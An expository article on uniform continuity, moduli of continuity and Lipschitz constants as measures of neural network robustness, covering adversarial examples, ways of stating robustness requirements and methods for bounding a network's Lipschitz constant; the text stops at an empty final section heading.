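# Uniform continuity and Lipschitz bounds as tools for neural network robustness

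## What continuity says about a network's sensitivity

A neural network is robust when a small change to its input cannot change its output much. Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way usually aren't robust, and someone who knows the network can change the object it predicts by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Uniform continuity and the Lipschitz constant, two ideas from nineteenth-century analysis, quantify this sensitivity by relating how far an input moves to how far the output can move. Researchers use them to define what a robust network must do, to prove that small input changes won't alter a particular prediction, and to train or design less sensitive networks. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, and their results may not apply to text, audio or control systems.

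### Networks, scores and adversarial examples

A colour image enters a network as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, here scaled between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, is a list x of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The network passes this list through a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W and adds a vector b (together, an affine map), then applies a nonlinear function to each entry. The most common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the layer computes max(0, Wz + b). Training sets the entries of W and b.

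The last layer produces a numerical score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. If "cat" scores 7.1, "dog" scores 5.0 and every other class scores lower, the network predicts "cat" with a margin of 2.1.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) treats the search for a damaging input change as an optimisation problem. Its classifiers compute a continuous score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious file and follows the slope of g downhill, looking for the lowest score within a fixed distance. In tests on PDF malware, where the attacker could only add keywords to a file, five to ten additions almost always got the file past a linear classifier. Neural networks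 seemed much harder to evade, but this was because their g was nearly flat across wide regions, which left the search no slope to follow. The search made progress once the researchers added a term pulling it towards typical legitimate files. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no attack would succeed.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value in range, and found a barely visible one for every sample on every network they studied. One of their networks for handwritten digits misclassified only 1.54% of its test images, but changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (root-mean-square, on a 0-to-1 scale) reduced its accuracy on the training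 images to zero. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors.

That contrast explains why testing on noisy images reveals so little. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets of such low probability that random sampling almost never finds one, even though nearly every image may have one nearby. Ruling out adversarial examples requires a guarantee that covers every input change up to some size.

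### Measuring the size of a change

"Size" needs a definition, which is the job of a norm. Write δ = x′ − x for the change from one input to another, with entries δ₁, …, δₙ. Two norms dominate the literature:

- the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), which is ordinary straight-line distance;
- the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|, which ignores how many entries change and looks only at the biggest change.

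For any δ, the Euclidean norm is at least as large as the maximum norm and at most √n times as large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so √n is about 55.4, and the same radius can allow much larger changes under the maximum norm than under the Euclidean norm. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually allow a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale. If every entry changes by the full 8/255, the Euclidean norm of δ is 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74. The usual Euclidean benchmark radius is 36/255, or 0.14, about a twelfth of that.

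Neither the maximum-norm benchmark nor the Euclidean one allows every change that the other does, so a guarantee for one does not give a guarantee for the other. For example, a Euclidean change of 36/255 can fall entirely on a single entry, moving it four and a half times as far as the maximum-norm benchmark permits. A Euclidean guarantee does imply a maximum-norm guarantee, but a much smaller one. A network that withstands every Euclidean change up to 36/255 must also withstand every maximum-norm change up to 36/255 divided by 55.4, which is less than one brightness step.

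### From continuity to the Lipschitz constant

Let f(x) be the list of scores for input x. The input radius r is the largest input change under consideration, and the output tolerance τ is the largest acceptable change in the scores. Each needs a stated norm.

The function f is *continuous* at x if, for every τ > 0, there is some r > 0 such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ τ.

If a function is continuous at x, then for any tolerance τ > 0 there is a radius within which the input can move without changing the output by more than τ. This radius may depend on x. For f(x) = x² on the whole number line with τ = 1, the input can move by 1 at x = 0, by about 0.05 at x = 10, and by only about 0.0005 at x = 1,000. The radius shrinks toward zero as x grows, so no single radius works for every x.

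*Uniform continuity* requires a single radius that works at every point. For every τ > 0 there must be an r > 0 such that, for all x and x′ in the domain, f(x) and f(x′) are within τ of each other whenever x and x′ are within r. The squaring function is not uniformly continuous on the whole real line, but it is on the interval from 0 to 10, where r = 0.05 is small enough at every point for τ = 1.

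The *modulus of continuity* turns this yes-or-no property into a curve. For each radius it gives the largest output change that any input change of that size or less can cause:

ω(r) = sup { ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r },

where sup (supremum) means the least upper bound, and x and x′ range over the whole domain. A function is uniformly continuous exactly when ω(r) shrinks to zero as r does. The demand that no change within r may move the scores by more than τ, at any input, becomes the inequality ω(r) ≤ τ. That is one of several competing ways to define robustness.

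Finally, the *Lipschitz constant* L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

If no such number exists, L is infinite and f is not Lipschitz. *Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) connects the two measures by expressing L as the supremum of ω(r)/r over all r > 0. The graph of Lr is therefore the lowest straight line through the origin that stays on or above the curve ω(r). If ω(r) is unknown but L is 5, an input change within a radius of 0.1 can move the scores by at most 0.5.

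Replacing the curve ω(r) with the line Lr loses information because L depends only on the function's steepest point, however small the steep region is. Dölz and colleagues give examples. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 is uniformly continuous with ω(r) = √r, so an input radius of τ² keeps the output change within any tolerance τ up to 1. Yet its slope grows without limit near zero, so L is infinite. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, has L = 1. On the interval from −100 to 100, the Lipschitz bound allows an output change of 50 for an input change of 50, although the output can never change by more than 2.

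L also depends on the choice of norm, so a Lipschitz constant can't be interpreted unless its norms are stated. For example, a function that averages the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with the maximum norm on the input, and about 0.018 with the Euclidean norm.

The symbols ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) mean different things in analysis and machine learning, which can confuse readers who move between the fields. Analysis textbooks write ε for the output tolerance and δ for the input radius. Machine-learning papers mostly write ε for the input radius and δ for the input change itself. An "ε of 8/255" in a paper on adversarial examples is therefore a value of the input radius r, not a limit on how far the scores may move.

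### Why the properties alone guarantee so little

By the Heine–Cantor theorem, every continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs is uniformly continuous. This covers practically any network whose scores are continuous, because inputs in practice lie in a bounded box, as Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*. Pixel values, for example, range from 0 to 1.

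The proof shows how little the theorem guarantees. For a given tolerance τ, continuity gives each point c a positive radius r_c within which the output stays within τ/2 of f(c). Because the domain is closed and bounded, finitely many balls of radius r_c/2 around such points cover it, and r can be the smallest of these balls' radii. If x and x′ are at most r apart, x lies in one of the balls, with centre c, and x′ is within r_c of c. Both outputs are then within τ/2 of f(c), so they are within τ of each other. The proof establishes that r is positive but gives no lower bound on its size.

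Uniform continuity guarantees an input radius for any output tolerance, but that radius can be extremely small. Dölz and colleagues mention the function f(x) = 1/|log x − 2| on the interval from 0 to 1, with f(0) = 0, which is uniformly continuous and is its own modulus of continuity. Keeping the change in its output within 0.01 requires an input radius of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

That example does not apply to networks made of affine maps and ReLUs, which are always Lipschitz. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) set out the reasoning in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Multiplying by W stretches Euclidean distances by at most the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. Adding b leaves distances unchanged, and the ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. Any finite set of weights therefore gives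 a finite L, whether the network is well trained, badly trained or filled with random numbers.

The main exception among standard components is attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind language models. Attention computes weights from its input and multiplies that same input by them, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input, much as with x². Luo and colleagues report that attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, though it has one on any bounded region, with known bounds that grow with the length of the input sequence.

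*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with controlled Lipschitz constants, concludes that because nearly every feed-forward network is Lipschitz, the property is of little practical use until someone knows the constant and has made it small enough.

Szegedy and colleagues described the mappings that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". This is literally true of a network's predictions. A prediction is a label, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog", so it jumps wherever the two scores cross. Brau and colleagues note that any classifier that does not give the same answer everywhere is discontinuous in this sense. Claims about a classifier's continuity or Lipschitz constant therefore refer to its scores.

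Szegedy and colleagues had found that the scores are steep, not discontinuous, as their own calculations show. They computed a Lipschitz bound for each of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and these bounds multiply to about 793,000. A finite bound implies that the scores are continuous, but this one would still permit an input change of length 0.001 to move them by 793. It is only an upper limit, and the true constant may be far smaller.

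If a network's scores are continuous and the correct class scores strictly highest at some input, a small enough change to that input cannot close the gap, so every input in some neighbourhood also gets the right label. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) includes this as a lemma. All the images that Szegedy and colleagues attacked successfully had such a neighbourhood, but it was too small to prevent the attacks.

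Brau and colleagues plot an example for one CIFAR-10 image, on which an ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer classifier, has a margin of 10.2. Changing the image by a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, half the usual benchmark radius of 0.14, can reduce that margin to zero, an average loss of roughly 146 per unit of distance. On the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 keeps its prediction under every change up to about 0.24.

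A small Lipschitz constant L does not by itself make a network robust. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 divides L by 1,000, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor, so every prediction and every adversarial example stays the same. At a radius of 0.14, a constant of 5 limits the change in the scores to 0.7. This guarantees that a prediction with a margin of 100 will not change within that radius, but gives no guarantee for one with a margin of 0.1.

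## Stating the robustness requirement

Developers have to state a robustness requirement before training a network, because training methods and checking tools both need a definite target. The requirement specifies a norm and an input radius, a limit on how much the output may change, and the set of inputs where the limit applies. Two people who both ask for "robustness" can choose these so differently that the same network meets one requirement and fails the other.

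### Which input changes count

The radius r should include changes that leave the right answer the same and exclude those that alter it. In trials described in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people picked out altered images most of the time once the maximum-norm radius reached 4/255, and more than 80% of the time at 8/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that 8/255 may be too large for an attack that has to go unnoticed. Whether people notice the change matters less when the goal is only correct predictions, since a person who sees speckling on a photograph of a cat can still recognize the cat.

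A perturbation of 16/255 can change what a picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) gives an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where an attack of that size removed the kerb next to a bobsled and added faint shapes to the white background. A network that changes its prediction on such an image may be responding to something a person would also see.

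A radius r can also make the robustness requirement conflict with the training labels. If two training images with different labels lie less than 2r apart, the image halfway between them is within r of both, so no single label for it can match both. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019) examined image collections in which almost no differently labelled pairs were closer than 0.3 in the maximum norm. A radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, should therefore cause very few such conflicts.

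A single perturbation radius rarely suits every input. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that an input deep inside the region of one class should withstand large changes, while a tiny radius may be acceptable for an input near the boundary between two classes.

Outside image recognition, a ball around each input may be the wrong shape. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) discusses ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose inputs include distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles. A single radius across those units means little. The paper instead uses boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each input. One box contains every situation where the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away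 and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft is flying at no less than 1,145 feet per second.

Boxes have limits too, since they can't express a condition such as "the height must exceed a value that depends on the horizontal position". Text is difficult because sentences are discrete. A network represents each one as a list of numbers, and a ball around that list may contain no other valid sentence.

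### Four limits on the output

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four requirements that underlie common training methods. Let x̂ be a known input whose correct class is y. Each requirement is a condition on every input x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ r:

- *unchanged class*: y has the highest score at x;
- *threshold*: the score of y at x is greater than a fixed number η, where the scores are probabilities that add up to 1;
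- *tolerance*: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ τ;
- *Lipschitz*: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖.

Casadio and colleagues call these classification robustness, strong classification robustness, standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness. The threshold version uses the score of the correct class because most training follows gradients, and that score provides one. The choice of highest-scoring class changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient to follow. An earlier training system that they build on sets the threshold η at 0.52.

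In this form, the unchanged-class requirement compares the prediction with the correct label, so an input that the network already misclassifies fails at any radius. Katz and colleagues compare it with the network's own prediction at x̂, so a misclassified input can pass as long as the prediction stays the same throughout the ball. Both conventions are valid, but they produce different percentages of inputs that pass for the same network. For tolerance requirements, Casadio and colleagues recommend comparing with the network's own output during training, because a penalty based on the correct answer mixes accuracy with robustness.

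Some of the four requirements imply others. If a network meets the Lipschitz requirement with constant L, its output changes by at most Lr within distance r, so it also meets the tolerance requirement with τ = Lr. The threshold requirement implies the unchanged-class requirement when η is at least 0.5, since two classes can't both have more than half the probability. This implication fails when η is below 0.5. For example, a correct class with probability 0.40 exceeds a threshold of 0.35, but the network predicts a different class if that class has probability 0.45.

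Neither implication holds in reverse. A class can have the highest score at 0.40, with the others at 0.35 and 0.25, which satisfies the unchanged-class requirement but not a threshold of 0.52. A function can also stay within a tolerance of Lr across the ball while changing at a rate much greater than L near the ball's centre.

How much stricter the Lipschitz requirement is depends on the constants chosen. Casadio and colleagues used r = 0.1, L = 10 and τ = 10 in their experiments, so their Lipschitz requirement implied a tolerance of 1, ten times tighter than the tolerance requirement they compared it with.

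### When class and tolerance disagree

The class-based and tolerance-based requirements have no such ordering. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with two handwritten sevens, one clear and one ambiguous. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the network gives the clear digit an 85% probability of being a 7. If a small input change lowers this to 83%, the class stays the same and the output stays within tolerance. If it lowers the probability to 45% and the prediction becomes 9, both requirements fail. On clear images like this one, the two kinds of requirement usually agree.

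The network gives the ambiguous digit a 51% probability of being a 7. If a small change to the input raises that to 91%, the predicted class is still 7, so the unchanged-class requirement holds, but the probability has moved by 40 points and the tolerance requirement fails. If the change instead lowers the probability to 49%, the prediction flips to 9. The unchanged-class requirement then fails, even though the probability has moved by only 2 points, well within tolerance.

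Casadio and colleagues argue that the class-based verdict is wrong in both cases, because they consider a jump to 91% on an ambiguous image a fault, but not a slight shift between two nearly equal answers. Their argument is persuasive if somebody reads the probabilities. But if a machine sorts letters using only the predicted digit, the jump to 91% does no harm, while the 2-point shift sends the letter to the wrong address.

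If no score can move by more than τ, the gap between any two scores can shrink by at most 2τ, so a tolerance below half the margin between the top two scores guarantees an unchanged class. With two classes at 85% and 15%, the margin is 70 points and any tolerance under 35 points is enough. At 51% and 49%, the tolerance would have to be under 1 point. A single tolerance for every input will therefore protect the class of some inputs and not others. In one experiment by Casadio and colleagues, a clothing classifier provably met the tolerance requirement on all 200 test images but kept the correct class on only 34% of them.

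The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on formal methods for neural networks also lists stability and sensitivity separately, each with its own criterion. A draft of the standard's next part defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input", which for a classifier is close to the unchanged-class requirement.

### Can a network meet a tolerance but no Lipschitz bound?

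Casadio and colleagues also claim that some models meet a tolerance requirement but fail the Lipschitz requirement for every L. They argue that for any fixed L, one can choose x so close to x̂ that the permitted change, L‖x − x̂‖, is smaller than the actual change.

A function can meet a robustness requirement stated as a tolerance and a radius even if it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. For example, the square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has no finite L, but it meets a tolerance of 0.1 at a radius of 0.01 everywhere on the interval. Requiring a finite L would rule out this function because it is too steep near 0, even if output changes of up to 0.1 don't matter.

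The argument fails when the output change shrinks at least in proportion to the input change, as it does for any Lipschitz function. A ReLU network with finite weights has a finite Lipschitz constant L, and Flinkow and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2021 paper, describe ReLU networks as Lipschitz-continuous. The claim therefore holds for functions in general but not for the ReLU networks that Casadio and colleagues trained.

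A weaker version does hold for those networks: for any L fixed in advance, some network meets the tolerance and exceeds L. Here is one with a single input, two ReLUs and τ = 0.1:

f(x) = max(0, 1000x) − max(0, 1000x − 0.1).

This function is zero for negative x, rises with slope 1,000 until its value reaches 0.1, and then stays constant. Its output can never change by more than 0.1, so it meets the tolerance at every radius. Its Lipschitz constant, L = 1,000, is finite but too large to be useful, because the bound Lr guarantees the tolerance only up to a radius of 0.0001.

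A small Lipschitz constant can be uninformative in the same way. The function tanh meets a tolerance of 2 at every radius, but its constant of 1 guarantees that tolerance only up to a radius of 2. Dölz and colleagues propose estimating the whole curve ω(r) from data instead.

L is also hard to choose. Casadio and colleagues rank the Lipschitz requirement as the most desirable of the four but the least interpretable, because it relates a distance between inputs to a distance between outputs. They ask what it would mean for two lists of probabilities to differ by at most twice the distance between two images.

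For handwritten digits, Flinkow and colleagues chose r = 0.3 and τ = 0.05 in the maximum norm, which means that when each pixel changes by up to 0.3, no output may change by more than 0.05. This requirement is easy to state but hard to meet. An ordinarily trained network stayed within the tolerance at 85.64% of random samples but at only 0.49% of the inputs that an attack found.

For a small gliding drone, they chose L = 0.3. The drone's network takes six inputs, including velocities, an angle and positions, and sets the drone's centre of mass to a value between 0.181 and 0.193. That range is 0.012 wide, so L = 0.3 allows the output to cross all of it when the inputs move by a combined distance of 0.04. Whether that is strict depends on what a distance of 0.04 means when it combines speeds with angles.

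### Near the data or everywhere

Each requirement so far applies around one input x̂. People testing a network usually impose it around every image in a test set, but this does not ensure robustness around images outside that set. A global requirement covers every pair of inputs in a stated region.

No network that predicts more than one class can meet a literal global robustness requirement, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between classes. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) points this out and lets the network abstain. The paper requires that no two inputs within r of each other receive different classes, though either may receive "no prediction". One way to meet this requirement is to return a class only where every input within r/2 gets the same class. Two inputs that receive different classes must then be more than r apart. A network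 that always abstains also meets the requirement, so the requirement is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

Other researchers exclude low-confidence inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) limits the global requirement to inputs the network classifies with enough confidence, since classifications near a decision boundary inevitably flip. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) likewise treats the unrestricted requirement as meaningful only if the distance measure avoids comparing inputs close to a boundary.

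Scores can change smoothly across a boundary where the label jumps, so allowing a tolerance in the scores avoids the problem. Katz and colleagues therefore define global robustness by limiting how much each class's score may differ between any two inputs within distance r of each other. Over the whole input domain, this is the condition ω(r) ≤ τ, except that they use a strict inequality.

Global robustness is harder to check than local robustness. A local check fixes one input and searches a small ball around it, where many of the ReLUs can only be in one state, either passing their input on or returning zero. A global check has to search over two inputs at once. The tool of Katz and colleagues uses two copies of the network and searches a larger region, which leaves far more ReLU states to try. In 2017 it could check networks with several hundred nodes locally, but only a few dozen globally.

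They compromised by setting a tolerance around individual inputs. They tested five points of an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, using r = 0.018, and proved that three met a tolerance of 0.01, four met 0.02 and all five met 0.03. One of those proofs took more than ten hours on a single machine.

Global checks have since grown in scale. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, tested networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons and settled 319 of 817 problems within their time limits. These checks were global only within a chosen region. For ACAS Xu, the region came from the aircraft's operating limits, but for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 it was a box around one image, extending at most 12/256 in each pixel. The check covered every pair of images inside that box, which is stronger than comparing each image only with the central one,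 but it didn't cover images outside the box.

### Two scores for the same two points

A small example shows how much depends on the choice between local and global requirements. Inputs are numbers from 0 to 1. The training set has two points, x = 0 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1, and the sign of a single score gives the prediction. Compare a straight score with a steep one:

- straight: s(x) = 2x − 1;
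- steep: t(x) = 10(x − ½), clipped so that it never goes below −1 or above 1.

Both scores equal −1 at x = 0 and +1 at x = 1, and both change sign at 0.5, so they give the same prediction for every input. The straight score rises evenly across the interval. The steep one stays at −1 until x = 0.4, rises to +1 by x = 0.6 and then stays there.

With a tolerance of 0.2 for the change in score from the training point 0, the straight score has a radius of 0.1, because it changes by 2r over a distance r. The steep score stays at −1 until 0.4 and rises to −0.8 at 0.42, so its radius is 0.42, more than four times as large.

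If the same tolerance has to hold between every pair of inputs, the ranking of the two scores reverses. The steep score changes by 0.2 over a distance of 0.02 near the middle, while the straight score changes by that much only over a distance of 0.1.

The straight score also compares better on its Lipschitz constant, which is 2, against 10 for the steep score. At the point 0, either score has to change by 1 before its sign can change. For a score with Lipschitz constant L, the input must then move by at least 1/L, so dividing the score's size by L gives a guaranteed radius. This radius is 0.5 for the straight score and 0.1 for the steep one, although the true distance to the class change is 0.5 for both.

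| | Straight score | Steep score |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant L | 2 | 10 |
| True distance from 0 to a change of class | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Radius that L guarantees at 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Radius at 0 for a tolerance of 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Radius everywhere for a tolerance of 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

A large tolerance radius at the data and a small global L are therefore different goals, and past a certain point they conflict. Suppose a score equals −1 and +1 at the two training points and stays within τ of those values up to a distance r < 0.5. It then has to climb by at least 2 − 2τ across the remaining gap of 1 − 2r, which gives

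L ≥ (2 − 2τ)/(1 − 2r).

For τ = 0.2 and r = 0.42, this is 1.6/0.16 = 10, which is the steep score's constant. No score with that radius at both points can have a smaller L.

A Lipschitz bound on a classifier's score, together with the size of the score at an input, guarantees that the label stays the same within a known distance of that input, even though labels change discontinuously. These guaranteed radii also qualify the statement in *The Price of Robustness* (2026) that Lipschitz constants can't support conclusions about the robustness of classifiers because of this discontinuity.

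The definition that Lassance and colleagues propose makes the choice between local and global explicit. For a set of inputs R, a radius r and a slope α, they call a network function F robust if

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ α‖δ‖ for every x in R and every δ with ‖δ‖ < r.

If R is the training set, this is the Lipschitz requirement from the previous list, imposed around each training input. If R is the whole input space and r is infinite, it is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. Between those extremes, one can plot the smallest sufficient α against r. Around the two training points, the straight score needs α = 2 at every radius. The steep score needs α = 0 up to a radius of 0.4, rising to 2 at 0.5, so up to that radius it never needs a larger α than the straight score.

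Lassance and colleagues prefer a local measure because they expect a classifier to change sharply near class boundaries and smoothly elsewhere, and a global constant penalises sharp changes everywhere. Their most extreme example is a score that jumps halfway between two training points. It has no finite L, yet α = 0 works up to half the distance between the points. However, the local definition places no limit on inputs far from the training data, and almost any function satisfies it if the radius is small enough. Someone who expects new inputs near the middle of the interval has good reason to prefer a score that changes linearly between the two points.

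If the aim is only to protect the predicted class, the choice between local and global constants matters less than the example might suggest. Leino and colleagues prove that whenever a function's local Lipschitz constants guarantee the classes of a finite set of inputs at radius r, there is another function whose global constant guarantees the same classes at the same radius. They construct it by replacing a steep score with one that grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, like the straight score in the example. They caution that training may not find such a function, and that the computed upper bound on its global constant may be too loose to use.

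## Estimating a network's Lipschitz constant

The exact Lipschitz constant L of a trained network usually takes too long to compute, so people estimate it. An upper bound is at least as large as L, so it is safe to use in a guarantee. A lower bound is at most L, and it proves that the network is at least that sensitive somewhere. Some popular estimates can be above or below L, so they can't be used for either purpose. Distances in this section are Euclidean.

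### Multiplying the layer norms

The easiest estimate to compute is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which for a ReLU network is the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. This product is an upper bound on L.

It can overshoot even on a tiny network. Take one input, two ReLUs and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

One of the two terms is always zero and the other equals |x|, so f(x) = |x| and L = 1. The first layer's matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second layer's is the row (1, 1). Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2.

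Both values of √2 are correct for their own layers. But the second layer stretches a change by √2 only when its two inputs rise or fall together by the same amount, which cannot happen here because ReLU(x) never decreases and ReLU(−x) never increases as x increases.

Layers can also cancel each other's stretching without any ReLUs. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave every input unchanged, so L = 1, but each layer has a norm of 10, so the product of the norms is 100. For linear layers, the product of the norms equals L only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

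*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes further reasons the product bound can be loose. One is a dead ReLU, whose input is never positive. The chain y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y) outputs zero for every x, yet its product bound is a million. Another is how the weights are scaled. Dividing a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's function unchanged, because ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) for positive a. This rescaling can still change the product bound, and increasing the factor can make the bound arbitrarily large.

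The same freedom to rescale can also tighten the bound. On a 3-layer digit classifier with 100 neurons per layer, Kuang and colleagues searched for the scaling with the smallest product, which lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a method based on semidefinite programming, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling gave more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. It can't improve the bound for the |x| network, where 2 is already the smallest possible product.

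The overestimate multiplies with depth. If copies of the |x| network are chained together, the result is still |x| and L is still 1, but the product doubles with every copy. Ten copies give a product of 1,024, and twenty give about a million. Kuang and colleagues cite published comparisons in which the product was too large by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰.

### Computing the spectral norm of a layer

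Computing the product requires the spectral norm of every layer. Standard software can compute this norm directly for a small matrix, but convolutional layers, the main component of image classifiers, correspond to very large matrices. For example, a layer that turns a CIFAR-10 image into 64 channels of the same size has a matrix with 65,536 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 200 million entries, most of them zero.

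*Power iteration* avoids building the matrix. It only has to apply the layer W and its transpose Wᵀ (the matrix with rows and columns swapped) to one vector at a time:

1. Choose a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Wv.
3. Compute Wᵀu and divide it by its own length. This is the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then report ‖Wv‖.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the part along the direction with the largest value comes to dominate. For a matrix that multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 1, starting from equal parts of each, the first three estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, and the true norm is 2. Progress is slower when the two largest singular values are close. If the second is 99% of the first, each round shrinks the part of v along the second direction by only about 2% relative to the part along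 the first.

The estimates approach a layer's spectral norm from below because the norm is the largest value of ‖Wv‖ over all vectors v of length 1, so no particular v can give a larger value. The product of the layers' estimates is neither an upper nor a lower bound on L, because each estimate may be too small while the product rule itself overestimates L.

*Gram iteration*, which Delattre and colleagues introduced for convolutional layers in 2023, approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, whose singular values are the squares of W's, and repeats the step on the result. After k rounds, the largest singular value is the original raised to the power 2ᵏ. The method then computes the final matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is never smaller than its spectral norm, and takes the 2ᵏ-th root.

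For the matrix with factors 2 and 1, this gives 2.24 before any rounds, 2.03 after one and 2.001 after two. The Frobenius norm of a matrix with 3,072 columns is at most √3,072, or 55.4, times its spectral norm. After ten rounds the root reduces that factor to 1.004, so the answer is at most 0.4% too high for any matrix of this width. Each round multiplies whole matrices, which takes more computation than power iteration's matrix-by-vector steps, and the program has to rescale the entries as it goes to prevent overflow.

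### Why an exact answer is hard

Computing each layer's norm exactly would not reduce the looseness that comes from multiplying the norms together. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing L exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute L in polynomial time for every network.

The Lipschitz constant L is hard to compute because the ReLUs can switch on and off in so many combinations. In any region of inputs where each ReLU stays either on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero), the network is a single affine map, and the spectral norm of that map's matrix is its sensitivity. L is the largest of these norms over all the on-off patterns that actually occur. A hundred ReLUs have 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, about 10³⁰, and working out which ones occur is part of the problem.

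### Semidefinite-programming bounds

A tighter upper bound is possible without trying every pattern. The product rule does not use the fact that a ReLU never reverses a change. If its input changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0.

For the |x| network this fact is enough to prove that L = 1. Let x change by a, and let ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) change by b₁ and b₂. Then

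b₁(a − b₁) ≥ 0 and b₂(−a − b₂) ≥ 0.

The output changes by b₁ + b₂, and expanding the brackets confirms that

a² − (b₁ + b₂)² = (a − b₁ + b₂)² + 2b₁(a − b₁) + 2b₂(−a − b₂).

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input does.

The trick was to multiply each ReLU's inequality by 2. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, automates the search for such multipliers. It looks for the smallest L for which some set of non-negative multipliers can be used to prove that the squared output change is at most L² times the squared input change. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a certain symmetric matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

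The result is an upper bound and usually not the exact constant. Suitable multipliers prove a bound, but *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) points out that a bound can hold even when no such multipliers exist.

The gap arises partly because LipSDP ignores the biases, the vectors b that each layer adds. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − c) has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1 when c = 1, so L = 1. When c = 0, the two terms cancel everywhere and L = 0. The weights are the same in both cases, so LipSDP gives 1 for both. Kuang and colleagues prove that in a wide layer, changing only the biases can move L from 0 to a value proportional to the number of neurons. A method that ignores biases has to allow for the worst case in every layer, and the resulting overestimate also compounds with depth.

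One version of LipSDP uses a separate multiplier for each neuron. Another uses a single multiplier for each layer, which is faster but gives a looser bound. The original paper also included a version with a full matrix of multipliers that linked neurons to one another, but later researchers found counterexamples, so its output isn't guaranteed to be a valid upper bound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) keeps the multiplier matrix diagonal to avoid this problem.

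### Solving the problem one layer at a time

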